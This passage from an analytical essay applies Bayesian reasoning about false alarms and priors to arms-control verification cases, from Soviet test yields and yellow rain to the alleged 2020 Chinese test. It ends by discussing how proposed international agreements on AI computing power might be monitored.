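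This gives a government a practical reason to let a falsely accused state clear its name and recover its losses. It also adds to the earlier worry about judging states by their reputation, because a government that treats a state as guilty whatever the evidence can give that state a reason to cheat and so make its high prior accurate.

### How far the assumptions hold

These models assume that each side knows how good the monitoring is. Suppose instead that the government cuts f to 0.1% in secret, so the state goes on cheating at the old rate of 0.42%. The PPV then does rise to 80%, and the government should accuse after every alarm. Its loss per 10,000 cases is about 610, compared with 420 if it had announced the improvement and cheating had fallen. Openness does slightly better in this example because it prevents violations, even though secrecy produces more true alarms. The advantage of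 secrecy would also shrink once the state noticed how often it was caught.

Some states also don't weigh costs in the way the models assume. Weissenberger's division of treaty partners into violators, compliers and deterrables shows when this matters. If committed violators make up 1% of cases, which is above the equilibrium rate of 0.42%, the PPV is 49% even if nobody else cheats. The government therefore accuses after every alarm, and the deterrables all comply. The prior stays at 1%, so cutting f to 0.1% raises the PPV to 91%, as the ordinary formula predicts. If violators and deterrables together make up only 0.1% of cases, the PPV is 8.7% even when all of them cheat. The government then never accuses, so they all do cheat, and small changes in monitoring again leave the prior unchanged. The rate of cheating adjusts to the sensor only when the equilibrium rate lies between the share of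 violators and the combined share of violators and deterrables.

Officials have often criticised game theorists for supposing that a state might break an agreement it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that to show a state will comply under a given verification system, an analyst has to work out what the state would gain by not complying.

The same method works for accidental breaches. Avenhaus reports that including passengers who forget their monthly tickets makes no significant difference to a model of fare-dodging. In the running example, if 0.2% of cases contain an accidental breach that the government considers as harmful as a deliberate one, deliberate cheating falls to about 0.22% and the total stays at 0.42%. Harmless breaches have a much worse effect, because they act as extra false alarms. If 5% of cases contain a technical breach, the figure used earlier, f is in effect 5.7% and deliberate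 cheating rises to 2.3%. Frequent paperwork errors make serious violations harder to identify, so helping states to report correctly may also reduce deliberate cheating.

The basic game also has the state decide only once, whereas a real state can choose when to cheat. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, a polluter will break the rules at some point in the year, the inspector has one secret inspection, and the inspector's loss is the time between the violation and its detection. On average, the violation goes undetected for 37% of the year if the inspection is perfect and 39% if it has the error rates of the alarm in our running example. The errors therefore hardly matter, and the inspector's main problem is when to inspect. A false alarm does extra damage here, because the polluter learns from it that the only inspection is over and that it can safely start violating.

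Avenhaus's study of ticket inspections in Munich roughly tests the theory against real behaviour. The theory predicts that the share of passengers inspected will equal the fare divided by the fine, and the Munich figures came close. It also predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare-dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, and that the inspectors didn't adapt enough to differences between passengers and times of day. When violators can anticipate inspections, inspectors catch fewer people and deter less than the model implies.

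A base rate from past records reflects the monitoring and responses of that period, so it needs adjusting when either changes. Under nuclear safeguards, the recorded rate of formal findings gives the alarm in our running example a PPV of 10%. If a new system cut false alarms tenfold and states didn't change their behavior, the PPV would rise to 53%. If violations also fell tenfold, the PPV would stay at 10%. An analyst who doesn't know how many past violators could have been deterred should report both figures.

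## Comparing past alarms with what was later found

In 1987 the Reagan administration published a list of twelve Soviet violations or "likely" violations of arms control agreements. The Arms Control Association, an American group that favours such agreements, answered it point by point. O'Neill compared the two documents to see what each dispute was about.

| Subject of the dispute | Number | Allegations |
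|---|---|---|
| Facts | 6 | Mobile anti-missile systems; underground tests above the legal size; bombers not dismantled; Soviet toxins in Cambodia ("yellow rain"); chemical weapons in Afghanistan; a biological warfare facility at Sverdlovsk |
| Meaning of the treaty | 2 | Whether a new anti-missile system broke the ban on "rapid" reloading; whether encrypting missile-test signals "impedes" verification |
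| Both | 2 | The throw-weight of the SS-25 missile; whether the SA-12 anti-aircraft missile had the potential to stop ballistic missiles |
| Neither | 2 | The Krasnoyarsk radar; the joint operation of air and missile defences |

Better monitoring could have helped with at most eight of the twelve. If a government is 99% sure that the Soviet Union encrypted a missile's signals, and thinks there is a 50% chance that this kind of encryption "impedes" verification, the probability of a violation is 49.5%. Perfect sensors would raise it only to 50%. SIPRI blames the negotiators for permitting both interception and encryption. SALT II's limit on encryption had no force in international law because the United States never ratified the treaty.

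The radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was easy to judge because satellites could photograph a building of that size and its location broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Even the Arms Control Association agreed that it was a violation, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted this in 1989. The dispute over joint air and missile defences depended on the terms of a secret understanding between the two governments, so outsiders could not judge it.

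Soviet accusations against the United States followed a fairly similar pattern. One was that the United States had fitted B-52 bombers with more cruise missiles than SALT II allowed, which Washington openly acknowledged doing. O'Neill thought many items on such lists were rhetorical, and that opponents of arms control had sometimes raised accusations to weaken the agreements.

Three of the six factual disputes have since become clear enough to compare with the calculation.

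### Soviet test yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* says the treaty was still stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan years, while Americans argued about Soviet cheating. It took effect only in 1990. By then each country had carried out roughly 300 more underground tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a 2026 paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP.

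American analysts estimated the yield of a Soviet test from the magnitude of the seismic waves that reached distant stations. To convert magnitude into yield, they needed data from explosions of known yield, and most of theirs had taken place in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs a lot of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and absorbs less, so the same bomb produced a larger magnitude there.

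A small difference in magnitude makes a large difference to the estimated yield, because magnitude rises by only about 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield. Seismologists were discussing a bias of about 0.35 in magnitude at the Soviet site. If the site did add that much, the Nevada formula would overstate yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410 kilotons.

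The estimates also contained random error. O'Neill notes that a 150-kiloton explosion could by chance produce an estimate of 200 kilotons, and that the strength of such an estimate as evidence depends on how much the estimates vary. Suppose that, after analysts allow for the bias, 95% of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield, and that any estimate above 200 kilotons sets off an alarm. The table compares a legal test of 150 kilotons with an illegal one of 300.

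| Bias left uncorrected | False alarm probability (150 kt) | Detection probability (300 kt) | Likelihood ratio | PPV at a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 87% | 4.2 | 32% |
| 0.15 | 66% | 99% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.35 | 98% | Nearly 100% | 1.02 | 10% |

If none of the bias is corrected, almost every large legal test sets off the alarm, so an alarm is almost no evidence of cheating. American analysts corrected for part of the bias, and much of the argument in Washington was about how large the correction should be. In 1986 the CIA reportedly changed its method and cut its estimates by about a fifth.

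More tests would not have exposed the mistake, because the waves from every explosion at Semipalatinsk first passed through the same rock. With the full bias, ten alarms from ten tests have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.2. An analyst who didn't know about the bias would give each alarm a ratio of 4.2 and the ten together about 1.7 million.

Settling the dispute required an explosion at the Soviet site whose yield both sides knew. In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests from close by, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk. Both tests were planned to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, which let them estimate the yield without relying on distant stations. The Soviet explosion produced seismic waves as strong as those from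 a much larger explosion in Nevada, as the seismologists who argued for a big correction had expected.

With the corrected formula, the largest Soviet tests clustered around the 150-kiloton limit, as one would expect from a country that tested up to the limit and no further. A single measured explosion can't prove that every earlier test was legal, but the charge of a "likely" violation rested mainly on a false alarm probability that was much too low. Distrust of the Soviet Union made the high estimates easier to believe, but even a neutral analyst who used the Nevada formula would have got the wrong answer. The joint measurement was an unusually good query, but it took 14 years to arrange, and the treaty wasn't in force during that time.

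### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the Soviet Union's allies in South-East Asia were using poisons made by fungi. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had said that aircraft released a yellow substance and that people then fell ill and died. They brought out leaves with yellow spots, and an American laboratory reported fungal toxins in a few samples.

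British scientists then found that the spots were full of pollen. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley proposed that the spots were droppings from wild honeybees, which leave the nest together and defecate in flight. The pollen grains were mostly empty shells, as they would be after bees digested them. Meselson and Seeley saw showers of these droppings in Thailand in 1984. The bees flew so high that a person underneath could easily miss them.

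The government's analysts had asked how well yellow spots fitted a chemical attack, but they had much less evidence about how often such spots appeared where there had been no attack. Suppose villagers would find spots in 90% of attacked villages and 60% of others. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, which would raise a 10% prior to 14%. Someone who had never heard of bee showers might assume 1% instead of 60%, and would then calculate a PPV of 91% from the same spots.

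The toxin results should have been better evidence, since bees don't make fungal toxins. But fungi grow naturally on plants and food, few comparison samples came from places without attacks, and nobody could be sure how people had stored the leaves on the way to the laboratory. Other laboratories, including the US Army's own, tested dozens of samples and found no toxin. If only one sample in five from a real attack contained detectable toxin, ten such samples would all test negative about 11% of the time, so ten negative results would cut the odds that the attacks were real to about a ninth of what they had been.

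The interviews had the same weakness as the leaves. Interviewers mostly spoke to people who had come forward to report attacks, and a later US government team found that some of them hadn't seen an attack themselves. Rumours in the camps and leading questions could also have affected many accounts at once.

The American government never withdrew its charge against the Soviet Union, and a few researchers still argue that some of the testimony described a real attack of some kind. The bee explanation doesn't rule that out, but it removes most of the physical evidence. Without that evidence, a public accusation was far too strong a response.

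The American government strongly suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and it was right, since the Soviets were running a very large secret programme. But a high probability that a state is violating a treaty somewhere doesn't make each particular allegation equally probable. The prior probability for the yellow rain allegation should have been the probability that the Soviet Union had supplied these toxins for use in these places, which was a good deal lower.

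### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 more than 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Reports reached the West within months. American intelligence agencies already suspected that the Soviet military was working on biological weapons at a compound in the city, and in March 1980 the United States asked the Soviet government for an explanation. It replied that people had eaten infected meat.

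Both explanations were reasonable given what outsiders knew in 1980. Anthrax occurred naturally among livestock in the region and can infect people who eat contaminated meat. A suspected weapons laboratory nearby made an accident much more likely than in most cities, but it didn't make a natural outbreak less likely. The most useful fact would have been how the victims caught the disease. Inhaled anthrax damages the lymph nodes in the chest and swallowed anthrax normally attacks the gut, but only Soviet doctors had seen the bodies.

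Nobody outside the country could therefore check the answer to the query. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented the meat explanation in detail, and some American scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible. But the Soviet authorities had confiscated the hospital records and could decide what the audience saw.

The political obstacle disappeared with the Soviet Union. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, said that the military had caused it. Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled anthrax. Meselson then took a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been during the day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military compound. Beyond the city, animals had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away on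 the same line, and records showed that the wind had blown along it on 2 April.

Bad meat could easily cause a cluster of victims, but the cluster would rarely line up with both a single day's wind and distant animal deaths. If that pattern appeared in one in 1,000 outbreaks caused by bad meat and in nine out of ten caused by an airborne release, the pattern alone would have a likelihood ratio of 900 in favour of a release. A sceptic who had given a release a 10% chance would then give it 99%.

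The suspicion was correct, and a query was the right initial response, but some people trusted the reply too much. The American officials who believed both the yellow rain and Sverdlovsk allegations were right about one of them, as were the people who doubted both.

### Iraq, 2002–03

Before the invasion of March 2003, the American and British governments were almost certain that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to revive its nuclear programme. They had good reasons for a high prior. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, come close to building a nuclear bomb, and hidden a biological programme from UN inspectors for four years after the 1991 Gulf War. Its records also did not account for large amounts of material it said it had destroyed.

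The newer evidence was poor. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that could have been used in uranium centrifuges, but specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets. The documents on uranium purchases from Niger were forged. The claim about mobile biological laboratories relied mostly on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. He was the source of about a hundred intelligence reports, which together deserved no more weight than a single witness's account.

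UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections, some at places that foreign intelligence services had suggested. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but they found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had tended to put such a lack of evidence down to Iraqi deception.

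When concealment is expected, an inspection that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there are no weapons, but it can't justify more suspicion. If finding weapons would raise the probability that Iraq had them, finding none must lower it, at least slightly. The next table starts from a prior of 90% and shows how ten independent rounds of inspection should change it, assuming that inspectors never report weapons that don't exist.

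| Chance that one round finds existing weapons | Probability of weapons after ten rounds find nothing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 88% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 40% | 5% |

A government can stay confident after ten failures only if it thinks inspectors have almost no chance of success. If it tells the inspectors where to look, as the United States did in some cases, it can't easily claim they had only a 2% chance.

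After the war, an American-led search team found no stockpiles apart from some old munitions from before 1991. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had partly wanted Iran to believe he still had such weapons, which gave him a reason to be evasive even though he had nothing to hide. Iraq's obstruction was therefore weaker evidence than it looked.

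Jervis later studied this failure and argued that better analysis would probably have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. That seems right for the autumn of 2002, when a well-informed outsider might also have put the probability of cheating above 50%. His argument is harder to defend for March 2003, after months of inspections. A PPV of 76% would still exceed the threshold for an accusation in the earlier example. But an invasion does far more harm than an accusation, so the threshold for going to war should have been much higher.

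### The Kara Sea earthquake of 1997

On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a small event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty the year before. American satellites had recently detected activity at the site, and the first estimates of the event's location did not rule out the site. US officials asked Russia for an explanation, and within two weeks newspapers had reported the suspicion of a nuclear test.

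Seismologists who added data from more stations placed the event about 130 kilometres from the test site, beneath the Kara Sea. They also found that a much smaller event had occurred a few hours later in about the same place. Earthquakes often have aftershocks like this. In November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had found no connection between the event and the activity on the islands.

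Location mattered so much because it was the main reason for the high prior. Suppose careful analysis would place 1 in 1,000 real tests that far offshore, and 9 in 10 of the region's natural events. The new location would then divide the odds of a test by 900. The activity at the site was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because crews there do much of their work in the short Arctic summer, whether or not they are preparing a nuclear explosion.

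The unlikely location should have made a secret Russian test under the Kara Sea less probable, even though a violator might choose such a place because nobody would expect it. O'Neill considers the same puzzle about a flash that an American satellite detected near southern Africa in 1979, which resembled a nuclear explosion. Some people argued that the ocean there was too rough for a test, but O'Neill points out that an implausible location might also make a violator feel safer from accusation. In his model, however, making cheating harder always makes it less likely, and a secret test under the Kara Sea would have been much harder to arrange than one in a tunnel.

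Small natural events had occurred near Novaya Zemlya before, though rarely. Ringdal (1996) had studied a suspicious one from New Year's Eve 1992 and another from June 1995. Extra data from stations on Russian territory let him locate the 1995 event more accurately than the international bulletin had. In 1997, too, the answer came from additional data rather than from debate about Russian intentions. The query was the right response to the first alarm. Most of the harm came from the leak, which turned the query into something close to an accusation while the seismologists were still working.

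### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

No later finding has confirmed or refuted the most recent alarm. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by "decoupling". Decoupling means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls his statement the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test-ban treaty, which China has signed but not ratified.

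On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded the event, which happened at 09:18 GMT and had a magnitude of 2.75. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion."

The United States suspected China before it made the accusation. In a report of August 2019, the State Department said that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but did not conclude that it had broken the treaty. In the following year's report, the department complained that China was blocking the test-ban organisation's access to its seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. China also has a motive to test, because it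 has carried out only 45 known tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and is expanding and modernising its arsenal. Satellite pictures show new tunnels and shafts at Lop Nur, its test site in the north-west, though SWP notes that similar building work is visible at the American and Russian sites.

#### The test-ban organisation's two statements

Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation (CTBTO), responded on 6 February that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day in question, and that later analysis hadn't changed that finding. On 17 February CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. Floyd said the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, that these events were far below that level, and that the data alone couldn't establish their cause.

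The two statements are compatible, but readers can easily take the first as a denial that a test took place. A system that can identify only explosions above 500 tonnes is very unlikely to detect a muffled test that looks like one of 10 tonnes. If the probability of detection, h, were 5%, the lack of an alarm would multiply the odds of a test by about 0.95, which is little reassurance.

#### What outside experts made of the signal

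NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the signal independently. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The known Chinese tests of the 1990s had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). The 2020 signal was therefore at least 100 times weaker in amplitude than the weakest of them.

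Even a confident finding that the source was an explosion wouldn't show that it was nuclear, since mines and quarries use explosives every day. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the monitoring network's data for small events in a wide area around Lop Nur, using the recorded waveforms of earlier events as templates. He found 30 in three days, while the official bulletin listed one. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, so he suspected mining and other industry. He didn't examine the 09:18 signal itself, but it came during the same working hours.

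The second event is now part of the argument. Stone (2026) explains in *Can it Be An Earthquake?* that a pair of jolts can come from a blast and the collapse of the cavity it leaves, or from two earthquakes. SWP prefers the first explanation and adds that the double signal fits neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts. The seismologist Steven Gibbons, quoted in the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, noticed that the American recording contains another signal from a similar direction, about ten seconds before the one officials had marked.

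CTBTO's coordinates fit the collapse explanation badly. They put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, but a cavity collapses where the bomb went off. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that they also put both events well over 100 kilometres from the test site, although SWP describes the source as beneath the site. Locations for such weak events may be wrong by tens of kilometres, so neither discrepancy is decisive. Still, the distance between the signals should count against any argument that uses the pair as evidence of a test.

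SWP estimates the yield by taking the State Department's figure of 10 tonnes for an explosion packed tightly in rock and multiplying it by 20 to 40, on the assumption that a cavity muffled the blast. SWP treats the result, 200 to 400 tonnes, as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, since permitted experiments are smaller. But the only reason to assume a large muffling cavity is the suspicion of a secret nuclear test. Without that suspicion, the estimate is 10 tonnes, and the size of the explosion is no longer a sign that it was nuclear.

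The multiplier is also uncertain. Liang cites a National Academies study that puts it at 20 to 40 for rock and up to 70 for salt. Liang also says China tested in granite and other rock at Lop Nur, while Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call the site geologically suitable for muffling because it is built into a salt lake. Kitov puts the multiplier for long, tunnel-like cavities at only 5 to 10, which would mean a yield of 50 to 100 tonnes.

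Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite pictures of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence against a test, because China could have used another part of the site or left no visible trace. If a secret test would show up in such a pair of pictures one time in four, seeing no change multiplies the odds that a test took place by about 0.75.

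#### A rough calculation

Kitov's search also gives a crude estimate of the prior. It found thirty events in three days, or about 3,650 a year, over an area of roughly 750 by 780 kilometres. A circle with a radius of 130 kilometres around the test site, wide enough to include both of CTBTO's locations, covers 9% of that area. If the events were evenly spread, about 330 a year would fall inside the circle.

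Suppose the wave pattern at the station in Kazakhstan has a likelihood ratio of 10. That figure is a guess, but a much larger one would be hard to justify for a weak signal at one good station when the source might also be a mining blast.

| Secret tests per year near Lop Nur | Prior for one small event | Probability that this event was a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 10 | 3% | 24% |

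The prior could be wrong in either direction. Many of Kitov's events cluster in two corners of the area, far from the test site, so an event near Lop Nur may be more suspicious than the table assumes. But his computer search may have missed many events as small as this one, which would make such an event less suspicious. With the example costs from earlier, the row for one test a year falls just below the range for a query, and the other two rows fall inside it. None of the three is close to the 63% needed for an accusation.

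Yeaw's confidence implies a very different prior. If "very little possibility" of anything else means that a nuclear test is at least 95% likely, a likelihood ratio of 10 requires a prior of about 66%. The State Department would need to have thought a test at that place and time more likely than not before it looked at the seismic signal. It may have had good reason to, since Rodgers and Bermudez point out that American intelligence agencies have many sources that outsiders lack. Intercepted messages about a test planned for that afternoon, for example, would easily justify such a prior. But if the decisive evidence is secret, the government can't expect others to reach its conclusion from what it has published.

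#### China's answer and the later talks

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. In July 2026, *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state-owned China Daily, defended China's record on the thirtieth anniversary of its moratorium.

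China's failure to offer a convincing alternative explanation strengthens the American case, as SWP thinks, but only slightly, because an innocent government may have no idea what caused two tiny tremors in a desert six years earlier. China's failure to open the site is better evidence. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, and that China and Russia declined.

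The dispute may also be partly about what counts as a nuclear test. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood the treaty to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that the treaty has no agreed definition of a nuclear test, and that in practice the boundary is more political than technical. They also suggest that an accident could have turned a permitted safety experiment into a small nuclear explosion. In that case, China might believe it had never decided to test.

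The treaty's inspections aren't available because it hasn't entered into force. The American and Chinese governments have instead talked in private. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) says the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 on confidential talks about China's growing arsenal and American doubts about its testing. A Russian summary of the same report, Говорит Москва's *WSJ*, adds that officials met alongside events in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, that China denied the tests, and that the two sides agreed to meet again in October.

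In early October CNN reported that the United States and China had also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. China raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) describes the discussions as informal and preliminary, and reports that they covered test sites as well as laboratories and that Reuters couldn't confirm the story. Like Sudan's invitation to American experts, the offer is only mild evidence of compliance. A laboratory tour would reveal nothing about what happened in a tunnel in 2020, though sampling at Lop Nur might if inspectors knew which tunnel to sample.

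On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) directly connects the experiment, which imitated a muffled nuclear explosion, to the accusation against China. The recordings should help analysts judge how probable the 2020 signal would be if there had been a test. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often earthquakes and mines near Lop Nur produce the same signal, which the recordings won't show.

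### Famous alarms and ordinary ones

Leaving out the unresolved Chinese case, one of the five factual suspicions examined in detail here, Sverdlovsk, turned out to be right. This doesn't imply that about 20% of all treaty alarms are true. People remember these cases because they argued about them for years, and a true alarm may be much more or much less likely than a false one to become famous.

At a prior of 0.1%, the alarm in the running example has a PPV of 8.7%. If true alarms were 2.6 times as likely as false ones to become famous, 20% of the famous alarms would be true. The share would also be 20% if the PPV were 50% and false alarms were four times as likely as true ones to become famous. The same five cases are therefore compatible with an alarm that is usually false and with one that is right half the time. Five cases would be too few for a reliable estimate even if true and false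 alarms were equally likely to become famous.

The public barely remembers most alarms. O'Neill mentions two from the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet medium-range missiles. In one, the number of missiles the Soviet Union declared didn't match the CIA's production records. In the other, someone apparently saw Soviet missiles outside the area where the treaty allowed them. Hardly anyone now cites either case, but a proper estimate of the PPV would have to include hundreds like them.

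We can't estimate the detection probability from famous alarms either, because they leave out the violations that set off no alarm. The Sverdlovsk alarm drew attention to a single compound, and Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

The cases are more useful as a list of innocent causes that analysts overlooked or underrated, such as cold rock under a test site, bees, a dictator's bluff and an earthquake at sea. Each made the false alarm probability higher than the accusers assumed. Analysts can look for such causes before the next alarm by running their methods on cases where they are confident that nobody cheated. For yellow rain, that would have meant collecting spotted leaves in forests far from any war. For the 2020 event, seismologists could take several hundred small earthquakes and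 known mining blasts recorded at the same station in Kazakhstan and count how many look like the 09:18 signal.

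## Applying the method to agreements on AI computing

No treaty yet limits the computing power that countries use for AI, but researchers have drafted several detailed proposals. Most focus on specialised chips. Developing a leading AI model takes thousands of these chips running for months, and they need buildings and power supplies that outsiders can look for. Algorithms and data also matter, but they leave much less physical trace.

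### What the agreements would restrict

Some proposals would limit training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a deal that would allow the United States and China to carry out training runs above a certain size only if they declared each one in advance and let monitors watch it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed a stricter agreement. Under the version in its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners would have to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The original wording would have let an evader avoid registration by spreading thousands of chips over many small sites and connecting them through the internet. MIRI has since added a limit on memory, which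 it estimates would nearly double the cost of such a network and force the evader to use five times as many sites.

Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, so some proposals would also ban certain research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, including whistleblowers, interviews and automated reviews of code. The paper leaves open which research the ban should cover.

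The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most elaborate proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor's post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the plan works. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can audit.

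### What could set off an alarm

| Alarm | What it might mean | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A chip fails to prove what software it ran | Someone tampered with it | A fault or a bad update |
| A rerun of a computation gives a different result | The operator lied about the computation | Rounding, hardware errors, software bugs |
| Chips are missing from the inventory | They are in a secret data centre | Smuggling, theft, poor records |
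| A data centre uses more power than its declared work needs | It is running something undeclared | Inefficient software, cooling |
| A whistleblower reports a secret project | The project exists | A mistake, a grudge, hope of a reward |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design in which devices on every cable into and out of a data centre compute a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the data that passes. Inspectors receive only the hashes, so they learn no secrets. They then pick some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the rules. The operator can't substitute other data, because its hash would differ. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a similar system that reruns the sampled computations to check whether they give the recorded results.

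### Error rates that nobody has measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a measured detection probability and false alarm probability for any of these five alarms under treaty conditions. Most of the alarms could not have been tested this way yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification and warns that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules on data centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

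The closest thing to a published false alarm rate covers only one cause of mismatches, random memory errors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites two studies, from 2011 and 2015, which found rates of up to about one and about 30 errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At those rates, a data centre with 100,000 such devices would have between one and 26 errors a year. But both studies predate today's AI chips, and neither covers more common causes of mismatches, such as chips adding the same numbers in a different order and rounding them differently.

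Even without test results, we can work out how reliable a rerun would have to be. Suppose a data centre runs ten million jobs a year, inspectors rerun a random 1 in 1,000 of them, and any mismatch sets off the alarm. If 3,000 of the jobs are illicit and a rerun always exposes an illicit job, the chance of catching at least one is 95%. If an honest job has a one in a million chance of a mismatch, the 10,000 reruns give a compliant data centre a 1% chance of an alarm. Reruns would have to be that reliable to match the alarm in the running example. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs every day, and at one million a day even that error rate would produce about one false alarm a day.

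Inspectors could instead wait for a second mismatch before raising the alarm. The detection probability would fall to 80%, but the false alarm probability would fall to 0.005% and the likelihood ratio would rise from 95 to about 16,000. As with paired sensors, this works only if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a single software bug could cause hundreds of mismatches at once without any cheating.

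The other alarms are harder to put numbers on. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that a sophisticated state could probably defeat attempts to identify what a chip is doing from its power use. A chip's report of what software it is running is only as trustworthy as the chip's security, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. A state that exploited one could forge the report without setting off an alarm. Satellite images can show large data centres growing, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one method among several, but they don't reveal what the chips inside are computing.

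Testing could fill some of these gaps. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls for hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to test candidate systems in short cycles and to publish confidence intervals where secrecy allows. He points out that scientists spent two decades laying the groundwork for the test-ban treaty's monitoring, which is too long for AI.

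False alarm rates will be easier to measure than detection rates, since compliant data centres can supply millions of legitimate jobs to test on. To measure detection, testers have to imitate a cheat. Cankaya notes that a state could rehearse its attack in secret on a copy of the monitoring system and use it only once it worked reliably. A system that catches 95% of simulated violations may therefore catch a much smaller share of real ones.

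### What chip smuggling shows about the prior

No treaty on AI computing exists yet, so there is no record of violations, and the assumed rate of cheating has to come from comparable cases. The most obvious is chip smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

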